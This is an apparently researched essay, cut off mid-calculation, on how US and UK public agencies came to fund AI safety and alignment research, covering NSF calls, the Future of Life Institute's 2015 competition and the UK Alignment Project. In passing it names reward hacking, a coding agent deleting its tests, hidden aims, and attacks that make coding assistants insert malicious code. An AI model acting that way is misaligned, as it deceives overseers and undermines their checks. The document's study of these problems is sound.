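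The company Voltage Park gave the pilot a million H100-hours, according to NSF. That equals the rented computing in about 19 of the $800,000 grants, but split among 900 teams it is about 1,100 hours each. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, attributes to NSF a total capacity of about 3.77 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second). If NSF measured this at the precision usual in AI training, it equals roughly 3,800 H100s. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about 400 times as many.

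One of NAIRR's official goals is to advance the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, but safety researchers have to share its machines with researchers in other fields. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects. One uses AI to recognise agricultural pests, another plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and a third tests whether AI can untie knots. The two closest to AI safety are a study of how attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

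NDIF is the public scheme best suited to alignment research on large models. Northeastern University developed it with the University of Illinois, whose supercomputer centre hosts the machines. As NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* explains, researchers can inspect and change the internal calculations of very large open models remotely, without running their own copies. One machine can serve many groups, so a student with a laptop can do experiments that would otherwise need many GPUs. However, researchers cannot use NDIF to study models whose developers keep the weights private.

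In March 2023, the British government's independent Future of Compute review, led by Zoubin Ghahramani, called for a national computing resource for AI researchers. The resource's largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 GPUs similar to the H100. It could do all the rented computing in the $800,000 grant in about ten hours, but would take about five years to train Grok 4. For academics studying moderate-sized models, Isambard-AI is a huge improvement on four GPUs for a few days, but it would not let Britain's universities build frontier models.

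### Open-weight models

Companies now give away models far better than any a university could train. These open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, with a difference in scores similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag may be longer in practice, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

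Either gap is small for most academic purposes. NSF takes about ten months from call to award, so by the time a grant arrives, an open model may well match the closed model the applicant had in mind. In 2020, an applicant would have waited about two years for an open model of GPT-3's size.

The best open models are now too big for most university machines, though. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even if a team compressed each parameter to half a byte, the weights would take 1.4 terabytes. The eight-GPU machine has 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory, so the team would need at least three just to load the model. A shared service like NDIF could get around this by hosting one copy for everyone.

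Open weights also give researchers only the finished model. A researcher can look for signs of a hidden aim in Kimi K3 and train it further to see what changes. But to find out which part of the original training produced the aim, the researcher would have to repeat that training with something altered, and only the companies can afford to do that at full size.

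## Whether safety researchers sought public money

The lack of alignment grants may partly reflect a lack of applicants, since AI safety specialists seem to have rarely applied for public money. Other academics were willing to seek funding for AI safety research when it was offered. Hundreds of teams applied when a private funder held a competition on the subject in 2015, but no public agency held one before 2023.

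### Nearly 300 applicants in 2015

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute put part of it into an open competition. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the competition's grants were the first explicitly meant to support mainstream academic work on AI safety. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that nearly 300 teams applied and that 37 shared about $7 million for up to three years of work.

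About one applicant in eight succeeded, compared with 22% of ordinary proposals to NSF's computing directorate in 2020. The grants were also smaller than NSF's. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), the largest was worth about $1.5 million, so the other 36 averaged about $150,000. The institute capped overhead at 15%, and some applicants were unsure whether to negotiate this with their universities. It also advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering dropping out because the application was long and the grants were modest. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals did drop out between rounds, perhaps for this reason.

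The institute had planned to spend $6 million. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, decided the good ones merited more funding, and added $1,186,000. This was enough to fund every proposal the review panel rated among the strongest.

Some of these projects were about alignment, while others dealt with law, autonomous weapons or the effects of AI on the economy. Kumar's summary mentions four that were clearly about alignment: three on machines that learn what people want by watching them, and one by MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. If four of the 37 winners worked on alignment and the applicants had the same mix of subjects, about 32 of the 300 applications were about alignment.

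The 32 teams had not necessarily been waiting for a chance to study alignment. Critch points out in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* that most academics first decide what to research, then fit their plans to a grant programme's description. Some of the 300 surely did so. But they would have done the same for a public call, so the competition is still a good guide to how many proposals an agency could have expected. Francesca Rossi, who won a grant and was president of a major international AI conference, said the competition "fills a gap in the overall scenario of international funding programs".

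### An open invitation from IARPA

At the White House workshop in June 2016, IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, invited anyone to send in research proposals, whatever their education. He was interested in large projects and in small studies, called seedlings, that could move the agency "from disbelief to doubt" about an idea. An attendee who published notes on the workshop concluded that seven- or eight-figure government budgets were available for suitable projects, and thought it would not be difficult to design research that helped with long-term safety and was practical enough for sceptical officials to fund.

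This was one visitor's impression, and nobody had tested it. IARPA would still have wanted an intelligence use and a way to measure success. But a seedling on agents that exploit faulty scoring rules could have met both conditions, and proposing one would have taken little effort. There is no public sign that any safety group took up Matheny's offer, although a rejected proposal might not have become public.

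Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had been less hopeful earlier that year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that some government funders were interested in the subject but appeared to "operate under heavy constraints". He did not name the funders or explain the constraints. He may have meant rules like IARPA's or the power of review panels at agencies like NSF. Either would have made alignment harder, but not impossible, to fund.

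Proposals also seem to have been scarce. Open Philanthropy had money it wanted to spend on AI risk, but Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants to make. Its staff asked 35 AI researchers outside their usual circle for a conversation and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 had spent little time thinking about the risks of advanced AI, and Karnofsky thought their field gave them little incentive to. Such researchers would hardly have approached IARPA about alignment unprompted. A call for proposals might have persuaded some of them to apply, as the 2015 competition had persuaded many "strong academics".

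### Who was allowed to apply

The NSF generally gives grants to American organisations, so the groups at Oxford and Cambridge sought public money elsewhere. Cambridge researchers applied to the European Research Council and a British research council in 2013, but both applications failed. Bostrom, at Oxford, won a European grant in 2015.

Researchers without an employer had a harder time getting public money, because public agencies usually pay institutions, while private funders of AI safety were willing to pay individuals. Many people in the field worked alone or in small non-profits, partly by choice. The essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* traces that choice to an early belief that universities were not ready to create such a field. Some commenters on the essay still held that view, arguing that universities are slow and that the need to publish pushes academics towards small problems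 they can solve quickly. Another commenter wanted research problems that NSF reviewers could easily recognise, but wrote that nobody could "just wish that into existence" while researchers were still working out how to frame the subject.

Some specialists could not apply because they had decided against university careers. It is less clear how far eligibility rules excluded MIRI, an American non-profit that published its own research. Many public funders accept research non-profits, and in 2021 NSF opened a separate route into one of its programmes to encourage them. MIRI's larger problem was probably its subject, since much of its work was mathematics about hypothetical machines.

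None of this applied to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which was part of a major American university. In 2022 it had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 doctoral students. Its research covered mistaken objectives, learning from people's preferences and machines that allow people to switch them off, and its members published at the leading conferences. CHAI was the American group best placed to win NSF grants for alignment.

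### Living on gifts

CHAI relied mainly on donors rather than public money. In *CHAI Progress Report*, the centre's director, Russell (2022), describes gifts from organisations and individuals as its primary support. The next year's *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) calls a meeting in October 2022, six years after the centre opened, its "first government-funded workshop". CHAI's nine professors may have held their own federal grants, which a report on the centre could easily leave out. Even so, public money seems to have played a small part in CHAI's work.

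Safety researchers with large private grants had less reason to seek public money. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to CHAI was worth $2.2 million a year, while the average NSF research grant was worth about $198,000 a year. To replace Open Philanthropy's grant, CHAI would have needed 11 NSF grants at once. With a 22% success rate and three-year grants, that means about 50 applications every three years.

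MIRI also depended on private money. According to *MIRI Fundraiser*, it won two grants in the 2015 competition, one of $250,000 over three years for its main research and one of $49,320 for AI Impacts, another project. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI had also received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, over $16 million in total.

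Plentiful private money explains the later years better than the earlier ones. In *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser*, the institute asked for $150,000 to keep going as it was and $450,000 to keep growing at the same rate. One year of an average NSF grant would have covered the lower target. People who knew the safety groups told the attendee at the 2016 workshop that these groups could use more donations. So at least some of the groups needed money when Matheny made his offer. If they ignored the offer, they probably either thought their work did not suit IARPA or never considered the government a likely source of funding.

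Private money was also not equally available to everyone. One researcher argued on an effective altruism forum that most academics found the movement's grants strange, if they had heard of them at all, because both the subject and the method of funding were unfamiliar. A young researcher who left a normal postdoctoral post for such a grant could damage their career, whereas an NSF grant would have counted in their favour with any university. Academics outside the safety community therefore had the most to gain from a government call for proposals.

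### The argument over NSF's request for topics

On 13 December 2021, NSF asked the public to suggest topics for the 2023 competition of its Convergence Accelerator, a programme in which academics work with companies and other partners to put research to practical use (NSF 2021). Responses were due by 28 February 2022. Responding took much less work than writing a grant proposal. NSF asked people to fill in an online questionnaire about the need for the research, the disciplines and partners involved, and what a project could deliver in three years. It planned to invite up to 12 respondents to discuss their ideas.

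About five weeks before the deadline, a small group asked for volunteers on two online forums where safety researchers met. They wanted many people to send NSF separate but related suggestions on AI safety. One of the organisers said this approach had worked before, when NSF chose disinformation as a topic for 2021 because a group of researchers had coordinated their answers to an earlier request. That choice led to $9 million in grants, including one for the organiser's own research.

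Several people advised against taking part, for three main reasons:

- Private money was plentiful. One commenter counted at least four major funders of AI safety and said that all of them struggled to find enough good applicants. The whole NSF programme was worth about $12.5 million. If there were good proposals worth $170 million, or 2% of NSF's budget, this commenter thought that private donors would pay for them all.
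- Applications were slow. NSF might take more than six months to decide and could still say no.
- People regretted taking government money. Another commenter had talked over the years to several people in alignment and effective altruism organisations who had accepted it, and thought that every one of them was sorry, because it had distorted their research.

Some also feared that NSF would fund weak work under the name of AI safety and so harm the field.

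The claim about regret is weak because it is second-hand, gives no names or numbers, and was part of the commenter's very rough outline. It does suggest that some safety organisations had received public grants before 2022, so not all of them had avoided public money.

Supporters replied that NSF's backing would give the subject a respectability that private money could not, and that the surplus of private money might not last. One suggested asking NSF to fund only research on the inner workings of AI models, which most alignment researchers considered useful. An organiser judged from the votes and comments that many readers supported the effort. The debate therefore shows that some influential people were reluctant, but it doesn't show that the whole community was.

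It also took place when private funders had more money than they could easily spend, so it is weak evidence of attitudes in 2017. But safety organisations kept relying on donors after conditions changed. Some time after the first dedicated calls, another writer, who thought philanthropy could no longer pay for all the work worth doing, was still urging them to apply for government grants.

### NSF pays for a workshop

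NSF awarded $93,856 for a workshop on "provably safe and beneficial" AI, which CHAI held in Berkeley from 7 to 9 October 2022. It is unclear whether the campaign on the forums contributed to the award. The 51 attendees included computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and government officials, and Russell gave an opening talk on how to keep AI systems safe as they become far more capable.

The workshop was meant to produce a research plan. According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, NSF would use the workshop's report, and one from a related workshop on ethical design, to decide whether to fund a programme worth up to $40 million over three years. That is up to about $13 million a year, well over half of what NSF's computing directorate was probably spending on robustness.

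In its summary of the award, NSF says the topic has a lot of potential but had been "very sparsely visited so far" by researchers in engineering and computing. This is mild evidence that few people had sent NSF proposals on it. But the remark is about what researchers were working on rather than the proposals they submitted, and one official's view of the field may not reflect everything NSF had received.

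NSF paid for 11 workshops in this round and then chose three topics for 2023: fair access to water, chemical sensors and designs inspired by nature. Neither of the AI workshops led to a programme. If NSF had picked three of the 11 at random, the chance of missing both would have been

(9 ÷ 11) × (8 ÷ 10) × (7 ÷ 9) ≈ 51%,

so the result is no sign of hostility. The programme was also meant for research close to practical use, which suited water and sensors better than alignment. What stands out is how quickly NSF took the idea seriously. Within ten months of asking for suggestions, and before the release of ChatGPT, it had paid for a meeting to plan a research programme on the safety of highly capable AI.

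### Reluctant specialists and missing calls

The specialists' reluctance can explain only a small part of the missing money, because there were few of them. Leech knew of 37 people working full time on alignment in 2020. If 20 of them could have led an NSF project and each had applied once every three years, NSF would have received about seven proposals a year and funded one or two, at a cost of roughly $900,000. Robustness research was probably getting more than 20 times as much.

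Most of the potential applicants were academics who did not specialise in safety. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition drew an estimated 32 alignment proposals. If half came from teams that could have applied to NSF, and those 16 had applied and matched the 22% success rate of ordinary computing proposals, NSF would have funded three or four. The chance of its funding none would have been about 2% (0.78^16), or 5% at a success rate of 17%, which allows for the usual bias against risky research. But these teams were responding to the institute's call for proposals. NSF's general competition was open to them every year, and there is little sign that they used it for alignment.

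The lack of a public call therefore probably explains more of the funding shortfall than the specialists' choices do. But those choices may help explain why there was no call. Agencies often choose subjects that an organised group has asked for. EPSRC required evidence of a community behind each of its Big Ideas, and coordinated responses apparently won NSF's support for research on disinformation. Safety researchers had asked the White House for funding in 2016, but the effort of early 2022 seems to have been their first organised approach to a particular NSF programme. NSF funded a workshop on the subject that year. An earlier attempt would have taken very little effort, though it might have failed because AI was less impressive in 2018.

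### Records that would settle the question

NSF could answer much of the question of whether safety researchers sought public money from its own files, without naming anyone. It would need to search the proposals it received from 2016 to 2022, including those it declined, and publish how many were about alignment, how reviewers rated them and how many it funded. Searching only titles would miss some proposals, because some applicants will have called their work reliability or human-robot interaction.

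If NSF found only five or ten in seven years, the main problem was a lack of applicants. If it found 50 and had funded five, reviewers or officers were probably at fault. With a normal success rate of 22%, the standard error for 50 proposals is

√(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.059,

or about 6 percentage points, so a rate of 10% would be two standard errors below normal. NSF would also have to compare the ratings with those of robustness proposals, in case the alignment proposals were simply worse. DARPA and IARPA could do the same with the ideas that people sent to their managers, including any seedlings that followed Matheny's invitation.

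A survey of the 260 or so teams that were turned down in the 2015 competition would be easier, because no agency would have to release its records. The Future of Life Institute knows who they were and could ask whether they ever sent the same project to a public funder, and either what happened or why they didn't.

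## What set off the first dedicated calls in 2023

NSF published the first US call dedicated to AI safety on 27 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Talks about the call had begun roughly nine months before that release, so ChatGPT did not prompt it. The British government committed large sums to AI safety only after ChatGPT came out, and the prime minister was personally involved.

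| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About February 2022 | Talks begin on the NSF call |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 27 February 2023 | NSF publishes the call |
| 13 March 2023 | The UK government promises a taskforce on foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
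| 24 April 2023 | The UK government gives its taskforce £100 million |
| 26 May 2023 | First deadline for proposals to NSF |
| 30 May 2023 | Leading AI scientists and executives sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI |
| 7 June 2023 | The UK government announces a summit on AI safety |
| 31 October 2023 | NSF announces its first awards |
| 2 November 2023 | The UK government launches the AI Safety Institute |

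### A year of negotiation

NSF's programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had a budget of $20 million, half for fiscal year 2023 and half for 2024. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the total, for NSF to pass on to research projects.

The person who announced the call online to safety researchers wrote that it followed a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential. The year may be approximate, but ChatGPT came out only 89 days before the call, so it could have prompted the talks only if they took less than three months. Which side approached the other first is not public.

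The talks with NSF began at about the same time as the campaign to suggest AI safety topics for the agency's Convergence Accelerator, a separate programme. Safety researchers had hardly approached NSF in the years before.

Even with a willing partner, the first awards came about 20 months after the first talks. Negotiation took a year, researchers had three months to write proposals, and NSF took five months to choose among them. If talks had started in October 2016, when the White House named value alignment as a research priority, the first grants could have come in mid-2018.

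### What NSF asked for

In each of two rounds, NSF planned to fund up to five "foundation" projects, worth at most $800,000 each over three years, and up to four "synergy" projects, worth at most $1.5 million each over four years. Funding all nine at the maximum would use exactly the $10 million available. American universities and non-profit research laboratories could apply, so an independent safety organisation could seek funding but a researcher working alone could not.

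Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF would return it unreviewed if one was missing:

- Components: the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it.
- Rationale: a plain-language account of what safety means for the whole system, based on mathematics or experiment, and why it matters there.
- Safety plan: the conditions under which the system should be safe, and an automated or partly automated way to find out how safe it is.
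- Validation: tests of the method in simulations, prototypes or working systems. Synergy projects had to include experiments on a real system.

The computer scientist who wanted to detect game-playing agents that exploit a faulty scoring rule could have filled in all four. The agents are the components, safety means earning points only in the ways the designers intended, and the researcher can test the detector on agents whose scoring rules have known flaws. NSF's introduction listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent, which also describes the failure of the coding agent that deletes its tests.

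But that phrase appeared only once, and most of the call suited other problems better. NSF's examples of safety were robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare disasters, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings and reliability when people make mistakes. None of them concerns a system with the wrong goal, although NSF said the list was not complete. NSF also required safety guarantees to be specified "clearly and precisely". As with DARPA's Assured Autonomy, this is easier to do for a vehicle than for a coding agent. Applicants could work with partial specifications, so the requirement did not exclude alignment research, but control engineers could meet it more easily.

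In the call, NSF was more welcoming to research on the inner workings of models. It invited methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting" what a model has learned, to find behaviour that testing from the outside would miss. In the online debate of early 2022, one supporter of public funding had suggested asking NSF for this kind of research.

NSF also would not fund projects that improved safety mainly by raising performance on standard tasks. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes is usually safer, but researchers and companies had plenty of other reasons to build one. The exclusion did not cover work that improves safety directly and speeds up AI as a side effect. For example, a new tool for examining a model's internals would have qualified even if developers later used it mostly to build more capable models.

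NSF also excluded defence against adversaries, which had been the whole subject of DARPA's GARD programme. It gave no reason, but it already had other programmes on computer security. The exclusion moved money away from a subject that agencies had funded for years and towards failures that happen without an attacker, including failures of alignment.

NSF ran the review and decided the awards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had no say in those decisions, though they could observe the review process and read unattributed reviews, panel summaries and the winners' reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. If the two foundations shaped the programme, they must have done so mostly through the wording of the call.

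### Eleven awards

In October 2023 NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned for the first round. They averaged about $990,000 each. The table sorts them by how closely they seem to relate to alignment, judging by NSF's short summaries.

| Universities | Subject | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Mathematical assurance that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour | Alignment |
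| UCLA and Illinois | Checking and enforcing safety constraints on AI that generates sequences | Partly alignment |
| Princeton | A supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes | Keeping machines within stated limits |
| Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning | Keeping machines within stated limits |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning guided by specifications | Keeping machines within stated limits |
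| Pennsylvania and Berkeley | Weighing safety against the need to learn in unknown surroundings | Keeping machines within stated limits |
| Illinois and South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes | Keeping machines within stated limits |
| Nebraska and Augusta | Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Keeping machines within stated limits |
| Wisconsin | Detecting data unlike the training data | Unfamiliar or rare conditions |
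| Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Power systems under rare events | Unfamiliar or rare conditions |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | Unfamiliar or rare conditions |

Harvard's project is the best match. Its title refers to generative AI safety in the "near and long term", and it aimed to develop checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. The UCLA and Illinois team hoped to align AI with human values and social norms, prevent discrimination and build public trust, so part of its work belongs under social judiciousness. Neither summary mentions a system that conceals its aims. Princeton's supervisor is an example of what the Singapore Consensus calls control, rather than alignment. It would help with a robot that pursued the wrong goal, provided that someone had specified which actions were unsafe.

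Most of the other projects resemble DARPA's Assured Autonomy. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid. The Illinois and South Carolina project was also about autonomous systems. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, lists transport, space exploration, health care and power supply among its uses.

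If the Harvard and UCLA projects were of average size, they received about $2 million between them, or 18% of the round. Over three or four years, that would be $500,000 to $660,000 a year. A generous reading of the two short project summaries would count this as new money for alignment, but it was less than the best guess at what publicly funded academics working on advanced AI risks were already receiving.

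According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a meeting of the programme's grant holders and other researchers, most of the grant holders had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) or cyber-physical systems (computers combined with machinery), so the subject of a call evidently does not determine who wins it. The choice of officials may have contributed, since only one of the four programme officers named in the call belonged to the division that covers AI. Two came from the division for the foundations of computing and one from the division for computer systems and networks. Another possible reason is that few alignment researchers applied.

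### A second round, and no third

NSF received the second set of proposals in January 2024. The total and the full list of winners are harder to find than for the first round, but NSF had about $9.1 million left if it kept to its budget. At least two of the awards began in October 2024. One, described in CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, went to a Purdue researcher working on self-driving cars in near-collisions. The other went to a Georgia Tech researcher whose project combined control theory and formal methods to make learning systems withstand extreme events. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the researcher received $400,000.

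Neither is about alignment, but the second shows how closely applicants can follow a funder's wording. Its public summary, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats whole phrases from NSF's description of the programme. If NSF had written more about unintended objectives, some of the same engineers might well have proposed work on them.

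NSF held no third round, and its page for the programme is now marked as archived, with no reason given. The simplest explanation is that the money and the plan both covered only fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so the programme would end unless NSF renewed it.

Some of the people involved had apparently hoped for more. When the grant holders met in Philadelphia in February 2025, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* said one purpose of the meeting was to "broaden the scope" of the programme. Six NSF employees attended, including two of the officers named in the original call. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* refers to 2023 and 2024 as the "first two iterations" of the call and argues that the government should fund AI safety because companies find it hard to make money from it. Researchers were therefore still interested, but no public source shows whether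 the obstacle was NSF's budget, its priorities or the lack of another private grant.

### What moved NSF

The open letters cannot have caused the call. The first appeared 23 days after NSF published the call, and the second came out four days after the first deadline for proposals. Political leadership probably didn't cause it either. Two national plans had mentioned value alignment, but no call followed, and there is no sign that anyone senior in government intervened in 2022. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the day before NSF announced the awards. That may explain the timing of the announcement, but the competition had closed five months earlier.

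ChatGPT seems to have changed how NSF presented the programme more than the programme itself. Its influence is harder to dismiss because it came out during the negotiations, and it could have sped up a slow approval or saved a proposal that would otherwise have failed. But the wording of the call gives little support to this idea, because NSF wrote about AI systems growing in size and gaining new abilities, not about chatbots or language models. By October, its announcement of the awards described the same programme as covering "generative AI technologies" and mentioned ChatGPT by name.

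University publicity changed in the same way. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) introduces one of Pennsylvania's projects by describing the spread of AI since ChatGPT's release, although the project combined reinforcement learning with robotics. ChatGPT may also have affected what researchers proposed, since they had almost six months between its release and the first deadline.

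Michael Littman, who headed NSF's AI division, explained the programme to Federal News Network after the first proposals had arrived. He compared it to the safety engineering of bridges and aircraft, and asked how software could stay safe as it kept learning from new data. His example was a face recognition system trained on too many white faces. He said NSF was trying to "respond to the moment" after ChatGPT, but he was referring to its AI work as a whole. His audience was federal officials, who were more familiar with biased software than with the problem of an agent with the wrong goal. Still, he didn't mention AI takeover or any similar risk, even though a foundation worried about takeover was paying for part of the programme.

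Better AI models probably helped start talks about the programme before ChatGPT was released. NSF began its description of the programme with the growing size and abilities of AI systems, and by early 2022 GPT-3 had been available for more than a year. But the workshop report calls the safety of robots and other autonomous systems "the catalyst" for the programme. Most of the grant holders worked on such systems, so they may have remembered the programme's origins in terms of their own field. Either way, progress in AI does not explain why talks started in early 2022 instead of 2020 or 2021.

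Co-funding fits the timing better. In early 2022 private funders had more money for AI safety than they could easily spend, and some safety researchers had begun to look to NSF. But the amount is very unlikely to have been decisive. Over two years, $5 million is $2.5 million a year, or about 0.3% of the more than $800 million that GovCIO Media reports NSF spent on AI in fiscal year 2023. NSF could easily have paid for the whole programme itself.

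Open Philanthropy probably gave NSF programme officers a reason to choose this subject. They had many possible topics and no particular pressure to pick AI safety, but Open Philanthropy had already picked it and would help pay. NSF had started its programme on fairness with Amazon in much the same way. If this is right, the call could have come years earlier, because Open Philanthropy was already making large grants for AI safety in 2018. But someone would have had to propose it, and NSF officers might have been harder to persuade before GPT-3.

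### What moved the British government

In Britain, the order of events suggests that ChatGPT prompted the funding. The government had warned of non-aligned AI in its 2021 AI strategy, but by July 2022 ministers had announced no research money for the problem. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, they promised a taskforce on foundation models, and in April they gave it an initial £100 million. That was three times the cost of UKRI's whole programme on trustworthy autonomous systems and about six times the cost of NSF's programme.

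At first ministers mainly wanted Britain to have its own foundation models and to use them in public services, and they described safety as a condition for doing both. Their reasoning was similar to that behind the autonomous systems programme. By June, two months later, the emphasis had shifted to safety. That month Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, and told a technology conference that the £100 million put the country ahead of every other government in funding safety research. He also appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about the race to build superintelligence, to chair the taskforce.

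The open letters may have contributed to this change, but not to the original decision, because ministers promised the taskforce nine days before the March letter. The May statement compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak had met all three of them six days earlier. He announced the summit eight days after the statement, so planning had probably begun before the statement was published. The letters, the meeting and GPT-4 all came within about eleven weeks, too close together to separate their effects by date alone.

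The biggest change over the winter of 2022–23 seems to have been how many people were paying attention to AI. ChatGPT was more capable than GPT-3, but it was also the first such system that ministers, journalists and voters could all try for themselves. Better models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 had been available for more than a year when the government wrote its 2021 strategy, and officials already understood where such systems might lead.

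Britain probably went further than other countries because Sunak had the taskforce report directly to him and his technology secretary, which let the taskforce avoid the slow route through EPSRC. Public attention does not explain the difference, since every government could see the same chatbot and read the same letters. Co-funding, the most likely trigger in the United States, played no visible part in Britain.

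In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the Bletchley Park summit. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of advanced AI. Ministers had first promised the taskforce less than eight months earlier. By comparison, EPSRC had taken more than a year after announcing the autonomous systems programme to start most of its research.

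The taskforce hired researchers to work inside government, mainly on testing the most capable models, rather than inviting outside proposals for the £100 million. The institute began offering grants to outside academics only later. In the autumn of 2023, a British lecturer with an idea for detecting agents that exploit faulty scoring rules could have applied for a government job, but still had to seek grants through the same open competitions as before.

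## How the calls since 2023 are designed and what they pay for

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened its first grants to outside researchers in late 2024. Over the next two years, funders in Britain and Canada tried most of the obvious remedies for the earlier obstacles, including specialist reviewers, short applications, decisions within weeks, grants to organisations outside universities and help with computing. These changes made public money easier to get, but alignment research received a large share of it only when funders named alignment in the call.

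### The first British grants

The institute's Systemic Safety Grants were for research on the risks of using AI in hospitals, banks, transport and other services that society depends on. Digital Watch's *AI safety institute launches £8.5 million initiative to enhance systemic safety research* gives a deadline of 26 November 2024, with results due by January. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented the grants as a way to build public trust and so speed up the adoption of AI. UKRI had justified its trustworthy autonomous systems programme in much the same way.

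The review process was also conventional. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. Each winner received up to £200,000, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

Only one of the 20 projects was clearly about alignment. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford proposed to improve the theory of how AI systems make choices, so that the choices would be safer and closer to what people want. A project at Edinburgh was fairly close to alignment because it studied whether AI agents playing games would collude without anyone intending it. Most of the others covered subjects such as disinformation, training for workers, AI in court decisions and the privacy risks of smart wearable devices. If the awards were equal,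 the Oxford project got 5% of the money.

In March 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which had just replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, opened a £5 million Challenge Fund and ran the selection itself. The institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits in any country. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reports that applicants would get a decision within 12 weeks, about half the time NSF aims for. The fund's priorities were mostly attacks, misuse and disruption to important services. It also welcomed other safety topics, so alignment researchers could apply even though the fund hadn't specifically asked for alignment work, as was the case at NSF before 2023.

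### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* poses two main questions, which are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they are trying to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place. The first question is about control and the second is about alignment, and both belong to the ideal that Jha and colleagues call takeover avoidance.

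The selection process avoided several features of ordinary grant review:

1. Applicants sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget.
2. The institute planned to draw up a shortlist within a week.
3. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert whom the institute assigned to help them.
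4. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full proposals. Each organisation paying for the project could also score them by its own criteria.
5. Decisions were due three to five weeks later.

That would have taken eight to ten weeks from the deadline. The institute announced the awards in February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, though winners may have heard earlier. The call still took less than seven months from opening to announcement, compared with about ten for an NSF grant.

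According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, a very large response for such a young field. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of £450,000. By then new partners had raised the budget to £27 million, not far below the cost of UKRI's whole programme on trustworthy autonomous systems.

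Only about 7.5% of applicants succeeded, a third of the rate for ordinary proposals to NSF's computing directorate. But most of the losers had written no more than a few pages. Suppose an expression of interest takes 15 hours, and a full proposal takes 171 hours, as in the estimate for NSF. Each award would then cost applicants

(800 × 15 + 101 × 171) ÷ 60 ≈ 488 hours,

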